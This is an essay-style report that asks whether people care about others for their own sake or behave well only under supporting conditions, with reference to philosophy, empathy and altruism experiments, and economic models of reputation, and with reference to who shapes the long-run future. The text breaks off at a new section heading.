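# Are People Fundamentally Good or Only Practically Good? The Question and Its Bearing on the Long-Run Future

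## What the distinction means

Most people treat one another decently most of the time. They pay for what they take from shops, give strangers honest directions and usually keep their promises. Why they do so is one of the oldest disputes in philosophy. In China, Mencius held that everyone is born with the beginnings of compassion, and pointed to the alarm anyone would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well. A few generations later, in the third century BCE, Xunzi held that human nature is bad and that goodness comes from deliberate effort.

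In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked whether people are fundamentally good, whether they are practically good, and whether the rest of humanity would like the result if one person ruled everything. He leans towards a hopeful answer because he conjectures that people's better motives tend to prevail over very long periods, but he defines neither "fundamentally" nor "practically". "Practically" is the more ambiguous word. It can mean that people behave well under present conditions, or that things would turn out well if somebody did rule everything, and a person could believe either of these and deny the other.

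In this report, a person is fundamentally good if she cares about others for their own sake, strongly enough to act well across a very wide range of conditions. She is practically good if she behaves well under the conditions that actually hold, whatever her motive. An intrinsic motive is a desire for something as an end, such as a friend's recovery from illness. An instrumental motive is a desire for something as a means to something else, as when a shopkeeper wants happy customers because they come back. Supporting conditions are circumstances that make good behaviour easy or rewarding, such as witnesses, repeated dealings with the same people, law, physical security and dependence on others.

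The dispute is over whether people are *only* practically good. A fundamentally good person will nearly always be practically good too, so decent behaviour under ordinary conditions, which is most of the behaviour anyone sees, fits either account.

An answer in the forum discussion *are humans fundamentally good* says the question matters in practice because it bears on whether we can trust people to do the right thing without instruction or systems, or whether someone has to build those systems carefully first. The answer also shows that a single piece of behaviour settles little. In its example, a man decides during a spell of anarchy not to plant a fruit tree, because somebody else might take it from him before it bears fruit. One could blame human nature because people evidently don't respect property, or credit it because they evidently don't believe in the fiction of property. The man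 might also be a sensible pessimist, or a handful of thugs may have spoiled things for everybody.

### Motive, robustness and endpoint

"Are people good?" combines three questions. The first is why a person acts well (motive). The second is whether she would still act well if the supporting conditions went away or temptation rose (robustness). The third is what she would choose after long reflection if she also had the power to get it (endpoint). Long reflection here means revising her values through more knowledge, argument and experience.

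The answers can differ for the same person. A clerk may be truly fond of a colleague, but not enough to refuse to sign a false statement against him when the police threaten the clerk's job. Another man may love his children for their own sake and make great sacrifices for them, but feel nothing about the village that his dam will flood. And someone whose parents drilled her never to lie may reliably tell the truth to people she dislikes, even when it harms her, because lying feels unthinkable and not because she cares much about them.

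Endpoint is harder to guess from either of the others. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that religious fanatics, Nazis and Maoists also care strongly about how the world goes after them. Such people may be quite unselfish, and robustly so, to the point of dying for the cause, yet almost everyone else would dread the world they would build. Conversely, a vain and greedy person might become generous after a few centuries of argument and boredom, though nobody has been able to observe this.

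### The ring, the shopkeeper and the fair-weather friend

Plato gave the question of robustness its most famous form in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BCE. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges, who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that he becomes invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He gets himself sent to the court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man and an unjust man would act the same way if each had such a ring. In his account, people most want to wrong others with impunity and most fear being wronged without redress. They settle for justice as a compromise because they lack the power to do better for themselves.

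Glaucon does not believe this. He wants Socrates to refute it, and Socrates spends most of the rest of the book arguing that injustice ruins a man's soul, so a just man has reason to stay just even when he wears the ring. But a man who stays honest for the sake of his own soul may not care about anyone else, even though his honesty is robust.

The ring is also a flawed test because it removes the risk of detection and puts a kingdom within reach at the same time. If a decent man does wrong with the ring, he may never have cared about others, or he may have cared a fair amount but faced a temptation that outweighed it.

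In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but this doesn't show that he acts from honesty, because his trade depends on his good name. Kant's distinction differs a little from the one between fundamental and practical goodness. He thought that only acting from duty has moral worth, so someone who helps others out of natural sympathy is likeable but earns no moral credit. That person plainly counts as fundamentally good here, because he cares about others for their own sake. Kant's point that the same conduct can come from quite different motives applies to both distinctions, as does his doubt that anyone can be certain even of his own.

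The philosopher Philip Pettit links motive to robustness. He thinks some of the most important things people give each other consist in a benefit the giver *would* provide in a great many circumstances, most of which never occur. His examples in *Restating the claims* (2018) are love, honesty and respect. A woman who tells her neighbour the truth gives him honesty only if she would also have told him the truth had things been different, provided that he still needed it, no weightier consideration stood in the way, and she was still capable of it. The circumstances include very unlikely ones, so a lover's care should survive even the discovery that her beloved has a name she dislikes, as Jack does in Oscar Wilde's comedy.

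Pettit argues that people care about cases that will almost certainly never arise because they want a different kind of protection from other people than from nature. Against nature, they want to lower the odds of harm, which is why they are happy to be vaccinated. Against another person's will, they also want her not even to consider betrayal an option. A fair-weather friend or an opportunistic truth-teller may deliver exactly the same benefit today as a true friend or an honest person, but those who rely on them remain exposed to whatever incentives arise tomorrow. In Pettit's 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, as Hurley explains in a review, the opportunist and the honest man perform the same *act*, telling the truth, but different *actions*, because the honest man is guided by the truth and the opportunist by his own interest.

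Hurley objects with the case of a stranger who has been permanently conditioned to favour you in all circumstances, perhaps more reliably than your friends do. You might be glad of it, but you would not have gained a friend. This seems right, and it is why fundamental goodness has to include care as well as persistence. It is less clear that the stranger's motives would matter to people living under his rule, if the favour really were that reliable. But conditioning might cover only the situations someone trained for, whereas a person who cares about you can work out what you need in one that nobody foresaw.

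Two further points bear on the long run. Pettit notes that a disposition can secure a benefit across all the ways things might go *now* without being very stable over time. A ruler who is robustly kind this year could have a different character in three hundred years. Hurley raises roughly the same problem as Glaucon. Pettit's reasoning explains well enough why I should want other people to have such dispositions, but it is less clear why I should cultivate them in myself if I could do better by cheating undetected.

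### Two shopkeepers

Ruth and Nora keep identical shops. Ruth wants her customers to do well for their own sake. Nora wants a comfortable income, has nothing against her customers, and has worked out that honesty pays. A customer hands over a £50 note for a £10 purchase and does not look at his change. Either woman could quietly keep £20 of it. (The sums are only illustrative.)

At first, the shop is full of neighbours. Nora would lose far more than £20 by cheating in front of them, so she gives the right change. Ruth also gives the right change.

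If there are no witnesses, Nora still gives the right change because she expects to lose more than she would gain by cheating. Shortchanging the customer would gain her £20, but she reckons there is a one in ten chance that he will count his money at home and shop elsewhere from then on. His custom is worth £500 to her, so her expected loss is £50, on top of any trouble with the law. Ruth also gives the right change, but she doesn't do this calculation.

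If the customer is instead a tourist with a train to catch, Nora will never see him again and has no repeat custom to lose. He might still complain to the authorities. With a one in 200 chance of a £6,000 fine, the expected loss is £30, still above £20, so both women remain honest.

If the law is no longer a threat either, because the government has fallen or the inspector is Nora's brother-in-law, her expected loss is zero. She keeps the £20, while Ruth still hands it back.

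In three of the four stages, nobody could have told the shopkeepers apart. The supports overlap, so removing one changed nothing as long as another was enough to keep Nora honest. People's continued good behaviour after a single condition disappears is therefore weak evidence of good motives. How many supports must be removed before the difference shows also depends on the temptation. If Nora could have kept £35 instead of £20, she would have cheated a stage earlier, while the law was still in force.

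Real people are harder to classify than either woman. After thirty years as a shopkeeper, Nora might give the right change out of habit even without the law, at least until she noticed that she no longer had to. So honesty at the last stage does not prove that it comes from care. Suppose Ruth's shop is about to fail and the customer leaves behind an envelope with £50,000 in it, or suppose he belongs to a people she was brought up to despise. If she keeps the money, her kindness to everyone else may still have been sincere. She had an intrinsic motive, but it was too weak or too narrow for her to count as fundamentally good. Fundamental goodness is a matter of degree, because "a very wide range of conditions" has no sharp boundary.

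A ruler whom nobody can remove is permanently in Nora's position at the last stage, but with much more to take. No witness can hurt her, she needs nobody's business, and she makes the law. She also has the power to get whatever she ends up wanting, so the question of endpoint, which didn't arise in the shop, becomes pressing.

### Two stories about the future

The distinction also matters when more than one person is in charge, as will presumably be the case in most futures. In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013), an AI alignment researcher, set out two stories that people tend to mix up. In the bargaining story, decision-makers want the best for themselves and negotiate with one another, and a world that suits them is good because their own lives have moral value. In the altruist story, some people in the future want to make the world good and use whatever influence they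 have to do it.

The bargaining story requires only practical goodness, since nobody in it has to care about anybody else. But it works only if some of the supporting conditions last, above all that each party still has something the others want. Those with nothing to offer can expect little from the bargain, and someone who depends on no one has no reason to bargain. The altruist story can hold without those conditions if some people have intrinsic motives and keep enough influence. It does not require everyone, or even most people, to be fundamentally good.

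What one should do today depends on which story is closer to the truth. Christiano says that someone who believes the bargaining story will want society to keep running smoothly, with effective governments, efficient markets, and people who know what makes them happy. Someone who believes the altruist story will worry more about what future people value and whether altruists have the influence and means to carry out their projects.

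Christiano thinks that deliberate altruism would account for most of the value in the future even if altruists controlled only 1% of the resources. Self-interested people may make a pleasant world for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many happy people as they could, or to make sure that later generations are beings who enjoy their lives. The future might instead fill up with machinery that experiences nothing, or with minds that crave survival but feel no joy. The argument relies on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and a reader who rejects that view should attribute less of the future's value to altruists. He also admits that his case on this point is mostly "vague hand-waving", so the 1% figure is best read as a strong hunch.

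He still ends up with much the same priorities as a believer in the bargaining story. He expects altruists to gain influence over time, partly because patient people tend to, so his main concern is preventing disruptions to that process. He says that if he thought altruism was likely to lose, he would work on changing that. Crawford, who doubts that the people with the most influence over the future will have good values, says that ensuring humanity's survival is relatively more important if the future is likely to be good, and that reducing the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is relatively more important if it isn't.

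## Whether people care about others for their own sake

The altruist story about the future depends on there being at least some people who want others to do well as an end. Psychological egoism is the view that there are no such people, because every ultimate desire (another name for an intrinsic motive) is for one's own good. Egoists think that even hospital visits and gifts to charity come from such a desire in the end.

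If psychological egoists are right, nobody is fundamentally good. Some people might still be very reliable, since an egoist with a strong conscience would suffer whenever he hurt anyone. But he would have no reason to object to a pill that removed his conscience.

The usual source for egoism is Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* adds Bentham, Mill and Nietzsche as apparent sympathisers, and describes egoism as arguably the dominant view in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, most philosophers explicitly reject it, and scholars most often attribute it only to Hobbes and Bentham.

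John Aubrey, a friend of Hobbes, tells how Hobbes once gave money to a sick old beggar. A clergyman asked Hobbes whether he would have done so if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes, because the old man's misery pained him, and relieving it eased his own pain too.

The claim that people care about others for their own sake is about motives, so the evolutionary point that selection favors genes that promote their own spread doesn't settle it. A mother may want her child to flourish purely for the child's sake, even though that desire helps to spread her genes.

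### Butler's reply

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered Hobbes in sermons published in 1726. If Hobbes did enjoy seeing the beggar relieved, when countless other events gave him no pleasure, Butler would say that he must already have wanted the beggar to be better off. People enjoy getting what they want, so the enjoyment depends on a desire for something other than enjoyment. The egoist notices that kind people take pleasure in kindness and wrongly concludes that they are kind for the sake of the pleasure.

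This refutes a popular argument for egoism, but not egoism itself. The pleasure may depend on a desire for someone else's welfare, as Butler says, but the person could want that welfare only as a means to something else. A gambler is delighted when his horse wins because he wanted it to win, but he wanted it to win because he had money on it. Some pleasures and pains also don't depend on a prior desire. The smell of a drain is unpleasant even to people who had no prior desire to avoid it, and Hobbes's pain at the sight of the beggar may have been similar.

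Butler also observed that a vengeful man may want his enemy to suffer for its own sake, even if he harms himself in the process. That desire isn't self-interested, so if it is ultimate, egoism is false, but it hardly shows that people are good. The same goes for an ultimate desire to obey God or to preserve great works of art. Refuting egoism is therefore not enough to establish altruism, which is harder to show.

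### Elaine and the electric shocks

From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the question by experiment. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling empathy for someone in need produces an ultimate desire to help that person. By empathy he meant feeling sympathetic, compassionate, warm, softhearted or tender towards the person. He distinguished it from personal distress, which is feeling upset, alarmed or anxious.

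Many studies found that people who feel empathy help more, but Hobbes could have predicted that from self-interest alone. If watching someone suffer is painful, helping is one way to stop the pain. So Batson offered people an easier way to stop their own pain.

In an experiment that Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 female students were told, one at a time, that they would be forming an impression of how another student worked under unpleasant conditions. Each watched a recording, which she believed was live, of a young woman called Elaine. Elaine, who was acting, appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals and to find them hard to bear. After the second trial she explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. The assistant on the recording suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter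 asked the student whether she would.

The researchers varied how easily students could leave and how similar Elaine seemed to them. They told some students that if they declined, they would have to watch eight more trials (difficult escape), and told others that they would be free to go (easy escape). Each student had also read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. To raise empathy in half the students, the researchers made Elaine's answers match the student's own, which they knew from an earlier screening. The other students read answers very different from theirs.

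If a student feels little for Elaine, egoism and altruism predict the same behaviour. She will leave if leaving is easy, and she is more likely to take the shocks if the alternative is to sit through eight more trials. If she feels a lot for Elaine and can't leave, both theories predict that she will help. Their predictions differ only for a student who feels a lot for Elaine and can leave at once. Egoism predicts that she will leave, because that ends her own discomfort without any shocks, while altruism predicts that she will help, because leaving wouldn't stop Elaine's pain.

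The share of students who agreed to take the shocks was:

| | Low empathy (Elaine unlike the student) | High empathy (Elaine like the student) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

The most important result is that 91% of the students who resembled Elaine and could have left immediately offered to take her place. Each group had only 11 students, so one student changing her mind would move a figure by nine percentage points. Even so, when escape was easy, ten of the students who resembled Elaine offered to help, compared with two of those who didn't. Psychologists later ran more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic. *Altruism*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that people who felt little concern for the sufferer consistently helped less if escape was easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants in the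 experiments by Batson and his colleagues who felt high concern were willing to make some sacrifice to help whether or not escape was easy.

One exception came in a later study, where Batson's group told participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave when they could. Batson had expected this, and it doesn't contradict his hypothesis, because a stronger desire can outweigh an ultimate one. But it matters for fundamental goodness, which requires care strong enough to survive temptation. These participants may have cared about the victim for her own sake, but not enough to accept a few minutes of harmless pain.

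### Other ways to explain the help

Participants who felt strongly for Elaine might have expected to keep thinking about her after they left, as most people would if they left their mother in distress. In that case, even an egoist would help her for their own peace of mind, however easy it was to leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget her fairly easily.

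Another egoistic explanation is that people help because they fear disapproval. They might think that others will condemn them more for ignoring someone who arouses sympathy. In a 1986 study by Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues, students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student from another state who hoped to find a friend. The researchers asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to focus objectively on her communication technique. They then unexpectedly gave all the students a chance to volunteer to spend time with Janet.

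Half the readers chose in secret. They received the notes in a sealed envelope, returned their answer in another, and were assured that Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. The other half understood that both the experimenter and Janet would know if they refused. In both conditions, readers who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had not. If empathic people help because they fear censure, secrecy should have removed the extra help.

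The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to improve their own mood. His group gave participants a harmless drink and told some of them it was a drug that would keep their mood from changing for a while. Empathic participants who believed this helped less, as his account predicts. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found a much weaker effect. Batson's group told some participants that they would soon have an enjoyable experience whether or not they helped. Empathic participants who were told this helped as much as those who weren't, even though they no longer needed to help in order to feel better.

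A 1988 experiment from the same group tested whether people help in order to get credit, including credit from themselves. Participants expected to be able to spare someone a series of shocks. Some then learned that they would not get the chance, and some of these also learned that the victim would be spared anyway. People who wanted credit should have been less pleased when the victim was spared without their help. But those high in empathy felt better when the victim was spared, and it made little difference whether they had done it themselves.

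In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed that when people feel close to someone or take her perspective, they may come to see her as partly themselves, so that helping her is partly helping oneself. To measure this "oneness", they showed participants seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and asked which pair best represented the relationship. They also asked how readily participants would use the word "we". Once they took oneness into account, empathy no longer seemed to contribute to helping.

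But someone who picks two overlapping circles doesn't necessarily believe that she is the other person. If Sophia saves at 30 for her old age, she is being prudent, because the old woman will be Sophia. Nobody in these studies believed she was the victim in that sense, and anyone who did would be delusional. Batson's group also found methodological problems in the three studies, and in two experiments they ran without those problems, empathy again predicted helping. Whatever the circles measure may well be one cause of care, but that is no reason to call the care selfish.

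### How much the experiments establish

In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw called the support for the hypothesis impressive. Twenty years later, Batson tentatively concluded that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the results. He cited Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true.

Batson's method of ruling out selfish explanations works only if he has considered all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one he left out. Many people believe in a God who knows what they do in secret. If a purely selfish believer also expected God to punish indifference more severely when the victim arouses sympathy, they would behave just as Batson's participants did. Comparing believers with convinced atheists would be an obvious first test of this explanation.

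Some of the remaining explanations are not egoistic. Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) accepts that people may also care about the welfare of a group or want to uphold a principle such as fairness. Others may want to comply with the norms of their culture. And some people may help out of habit, with no ultimate desire behind it, because helping benefited them in the past. None of Batson's experiments could rule out these explanations, because he designed them to test altruism against selfishness.

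Another worry is that many psychology experiments from this period used few participants and might not replicate. However, William McAuliffe and colleagues registered their plan in advance, recruited 680 people online, and in 2018 found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. Their result is weaker evidence about the motive for helping.

Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder (2010) argue in *Altruism* that the experiments have made "illuminating progress" without resolving the debate. That seems fair. The simplest kinds of egoism, on which people help to escape an upsetting situation or to look good, now fit the evidence badly, and the surviving versions tend to make the selfish reward internal or supernatural. This progress has practical value for anyone worried about unaccountable rulers, because a ruler would still have her conscience in power but could stop fearing disapproval.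 Less encouragingly, most of the evidence comes from sessions of an hour or so in which helping required only a small sacrifice from students, and the researchers had chosen the victim to be sympathetic.

### Toddlers and infants

Adults have had decades to learn that being kind benefits them. If very young children help without prompting, the case for intrinsic motives looks stronger.

In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported an experiment with 24 children aged 18 months. An adult ran into trouble in ten situations, such as dropping a clothes peg and reaching for it in vain, or walking into the closed doors of a cupboard with his hands full. In matched control situations he threw the peg down on purpose or bumped into the cupboard for no evident reason. He didn't thank or reward the children. Of the 24, 22 helped at least once, and in most of the tasks the children did significantly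 more for him when he needed help than when he didn't. When they helped, about 84% of the time they did so within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or named his problem.

Later studies from the same laboratory found that toddlers would leave an attractive toy or climb over obstacles to help, and that they helped when their parents were out of the room. Giving 20-month-olds a toy as a reward made them less likely to help afterwards, which suggests that they had not been helping for personal gain.

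But children may help without caring about the person they help. An 18-month-old who returns a peg may enjoy joining in, or enjoy finishing what somebody else started. Batson (2009) himself thought that much of children's helping probably doesn't come from empathy, and found it very plausible that it isn't altruistic at all. Parents may also have rewarded these children for helping many times before they came to the laboratory. Children seem to learn sophisticated ways of managing their reputation only when they are older, so that motive is less likely, but toddlers may still help because they like being smiled at.

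In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello studied what toddlers want when they help. Two-year-olds watched an adult who needed an object he couldn't reach. Some children were free to help him. Parents held the others back, and either another adult helped or nobody did. The researchers measured the children's pupils before and after, since pupils widen with arousal. The children's pupils were smaller after the adult got help than when he didn't, and about equally small whether the child or someone else had helped.

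A child who wanted praise, or the pleasure of helping, should have stayed keyed up when a stranger did the job instead. The result therefore counts against credit-seeking, much as Batson's 1988 study does for adults. It doesn't rule out Hobbes's explanation, that people help to relieve their own discomfort. If a toddler finds the sight of an unmet need unpleasant, anyone's help will end the unpleasantness, and the children held by a parent had no easy way to leave. Nobody appears to have built a good toddler version of the Elaine experiment.

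The best-known finding about even younger children has not held up well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character, with eyes, struggling to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either the second or the third, 14 out of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence of an inborn moral sense.

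ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then repeated the hill study with a plan registered in advance and reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. Of these infants, 49.34% preferred the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a comparison where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up, which didn't differ reliably from chance either.

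The replication tested only one procedure, and infants might show a preference for helpers with a different procedure or at a later age. But even that preference would be fairly indirect evidence of good motives, since a selfish adult also prefers helpful people because he may need help himself. The toddlers who fetch things for others are better evidence than infants who choose between toys.

### Is the first impulse the kind one?

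People may be good by instinct and become selfish when they stop to think. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed something close to this in 2012. They put strangers into anonymous online groups of four and gave each 40 cents. The researchers doubled whatever the players put into a common pot and divided it equally among all four. If everyone contributed everything, each would finish with 80 cents. But each cent contributed returned only half a cent to the player who gave it, so a selfish player would keep his money. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. Among those who kept to these limits, the hurried players contributed more.

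The weakness was in counting only players who "kept to these limits". Suppose people who find the game confusing, or who feel torn, take longer than ten seconds. Excluding them from only the hurried group means the two groups no longer match, even though the researchers assigned players at random.

In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues coordinated a registered replication of one of the original experiments in 21 laboratories. About 66% of the hurried participants missed the deadline, while about 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early. Among participants who followed the timing instructions, the hurried group contributed about 10 percentage points more than the other group, fairly close to the original 15. With everyone included, the difference was −0.37 points, practically zero. The natural reading is that people who decide quickly are more cooperative, but that hurrying people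 doesn't make them cooperate more.

Amanda Kvarven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 meta-analysis of 82 experiments with roughly 29,000 participants. The experiments tried to make people rely on intuition through time pressure, mental distraction, fatigue and other methods. This had a small positive effect overall, but the effect was no longer detectable without six experiments that encouraged participants to follow emotion rather than reason. Telling people to trust their feelings may also hint at what the experimenter wants to see.

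Even a large effect would not have clearly shown that people care about others for their own sake. Rand's own explanation was that people learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, and then carry the habit into a one-off game where it doesn't. That habit is still a form of practical goodness, because people acquired it by benefiting from cooperation. Nora, similarly, keeps giving the right change out of habit after the law has gone, until she stops to think.

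Empathy itself may come more readily. In another meta-analysis from 2020, McAuliffe and colleagues looked at the instructions that experimenters such as Batson use to raise or lower empathy. Compared with giving no instructions, telling people to remain objective reduced their concern, but telling them to imagine the sufferer's feelings didn't significantly increase it. It seems that people faced with vivid suffering tend to sympathise unless something stops them. If so, readers who offered little to Janet after attending to her technique may have been colder than people ordinarily are. A ruler, however, mostly learns of suffering through reports, and keeping an objective distance is arguably part of her job.

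### How much care varies, and whom it reaches

People vary a great deal around the average. At one end are those who give a kidney to a stranger. They accept surgery, weeks of recovery and a small risk of death, often for somebody they will never meet. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 such donors with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in recognising and responding to fear, and it reacted more strongly to pictures of frightened faces.

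People high in psychopathy tend to show the opposite pattern. Psychopathy is a lasting combination of traits such as callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and recklessness. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that about 4.5% of adults in the general population have psychopathy when all measures are combined, but 1.2% when it is assessed with the clinical checklist that many specialists treat as the standard. The traits run along a continuum, so the estimate depends partly on where researchers set the cutoff.

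Far more people are over the clinical threshold than donate a kidney to a stranger, which only a few hundred people a year do in the United States. This is weak evidence about the balance of good and bad motives in the population, because many people generous enough to donate have never considered it or aren't healthy enough. Marsh's sample was also small, and a brain scan can't show whether a larger amygdala made anyone generous.

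People who lack empathy are not always incapable of it. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed offenders with psychopathy films of hands being hurt or caressed. Brain regions that normally respond to other people's sensations were less active in them than in the comparison group. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. Some of these offenders may be able to empathise but seldom try.

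Among ordinary people, the more important limit may be on whom they care about. A team including Marsh found in 2017 that people give up less money for someone the more socially distant that person is. Kidney donors' generosity declined much less steeply with distance. Most people care most about family and friends and less about strangers, which matters a good deal if one person's values are to shape the lives of billions of people she has never met.

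To make students care about a stranger, the researchers in the Elaine experiment used a questionnaire that made her seem like them. Of the 11 students who could easily leave and had read that Elaine's values and interests were very different from their own, nine left her to the shocks. But similarity isn't the only thing that prompts concern. In a 2005 study, Batson and colleagues found that students felt more empathy for an injured child, dog or puppy than for an injured fellow student, although the student was the most like them. Batson took this to mean that concern for strangers may be an extension of the tenderness people feel for their young. If so, it could reach well beyond their own group, but perhaps not to people who look neither familiar nor vulnerable.

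Real care for one person can also harm others. In 1995 Batson's group told participants about Sheri Summers, a terminally ill child on a waiting list for a treatment that would improve her remaining time. Participants could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. Participants could presumably have sympathised just as easily with the other children, but nobody had asked them to imagine how those children felt.

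## How observation, reward and punishment sustain good behaviour

The students who took Elaine's shocks gained almost nothing by it, but most everyday decency benefits the person who practises it at least a little. A man who returns a borrowed ladder may care about its owner, but he will also want to borrow it again, and he would be embarrassed to meet the owner if he kept it. Measuring how much each motive contributes to his honesty requires changing one while holding the others constant.

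### A rule for when people behave well

Suppose a person behaves well whenever

v + p·r ≥ c

where v is the strength of her intrinsic motive, p is the chance that others observe her, r is the reputation she has at stake, and c is the cost of behaving well, including whatever she could have gained by cheating. This is a stripped-down form of a model by two economists. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, treat every good deed as the product of an intrinsic motive, a material reward and a concern for reputation, in proportions that nobody else can see.

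Take 100 people with r = 8 and c = 7. Twenty of them care a great deal about others (v = 10), sixty care somewhat (v = 3), and twenty don't care at all (v = 0). Rearranged, the rule is that a person behaves well if her v is at least c − p·r.

| Chance of being observed (p) | Cost (c) | Lowest v that is enough | People who behave well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 80 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
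| 1 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

When observation is certain, all 100 people behave well, but they would do so even if every one of them had a v of zero. So would someone with mild ill will towards her neighbours (a v of −1). Near-universal good conduct is therefore weak evidence about v. Universal bad conduct can be equally weak evidence, since nobody behaves well at a cost of 20, although a fifth of these people care a great deal.

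Removing the observers leaves only 20 people behaving well, and raising the cost to 12 while keeping the observers leaves the same 20. They come closest to being fundamentally good, but even they stop behaving well when nobody is watching and the cost exceeds 10. The 60 people in the middle behave well as long as there is an even chance that somebody is watching.

The rule simplifies in two ways that matter later. First, it treats r as fixed, but a person's reputation depends on what observers infer, which depends on what everyone else does. Suppose observers assume that a person has the average v of those who act as she does. If only the 20 kindest people behave well, observers rate them at 10 and the other 80 at 2.25, so good conduct improves a person's standing by 7.75 points. If 80 people behave well, they are rated at 4.75 and the rest at zero, so the gap shrinks to 4.75. In this example,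 good conduct improves a person's reputation less as it becomes more common. But Bénabou and Tirole show that the reverse can happen where few people have weak motives and good excuses are rare. Anyone who refuses is then seen as one of those few, and each person who conforms makes refusal more shameful for the others, so the same population could settle into either widespread decency or widespread neglect.

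The second is that a person can observe herself. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past actions. Someone who wants to think well of herself may therefore behave well even when nobody is watching. That would make her honesty fairly robust, but, like Plato's just man, she could be honest without caring about anyone else.

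### What a real audience does

Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's study of postal voting in Switzerland. Postal voting made voting easier, so c fell. But neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polling station, so p fell too. Turnout didn't rise overall, and it went down in small communes, where people presumably notice who votes.

Erez Yoeli and colleagues changed p more directly in a field experiment reported in 2013. They invited Californian residents to join a blackout-prevention scheme that let the electricity company turn down their air conditioning when demand was high. Some sign-up sheets, hung in shared areas, asked for a name and flat number, and others only for a code that meant nothing to the neighbours. About three times as many people signed up on the sheets with names. Most residents signed neither kind of sheet, so for them the inconvenience seems to have outweighed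 both public spirit and reputation.

Pictures of watching eyes don't seem to be enough to sustain good behaviour. In 2006 Melissa Bateson and colleagues at Newcastle University reported that their coworkers put nearly three times as much money into a coffee-room honesty box when a photograph of eyes hung above it as when a photograph of flowers did. But in 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments on watching eyes and found that the images didn't make people more generous.

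### The dictator game

Economists usually use the dictator game to study generosity without an audience. One participant, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who can do nothing about the decision. Dictators expect no favour or revenge in return, so they would keep everything if they cared only about money.

In a dictator game, one participant, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the results of more than a hundred studies and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average and that almost two-thirds gave something. The precise figure depends on how experimenters run the game. Grech and his co-authors divided Engel's studies into those in which half the participants decided and those in which everyone decided and a draw then settled whose decisions counted.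 Giving differed between these versions in a way that probably distorted earlier comparisons.

The sums in dictator games are often tiny. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people online to split £1 with another participant. Some played for real money, some for a one in ten chance of it, and some for imaginary money. Average giving didn't differ significantly between the groups. This is some evidence that hypothetical questions can stand in for real payments, but it also suggests that the cost of giving at these stakes is too close to zero to test anyone very hard.

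In a study Ryan Dwyer and colleagues reported in 2023, two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity, though much of the money went to family and friends. Half had to announce their spending on Twitter and half had to keep it private, yet the two groups were about equally generous, which the researchers hadn't expected. Even the private group, however, knew that researchers would read their reports.

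In the ordinary dictator game, the dictator is anonymous to the recipient but often not to the experimenter. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged the game in 1994 so that even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, giving fell by roughly half.

### The option to take

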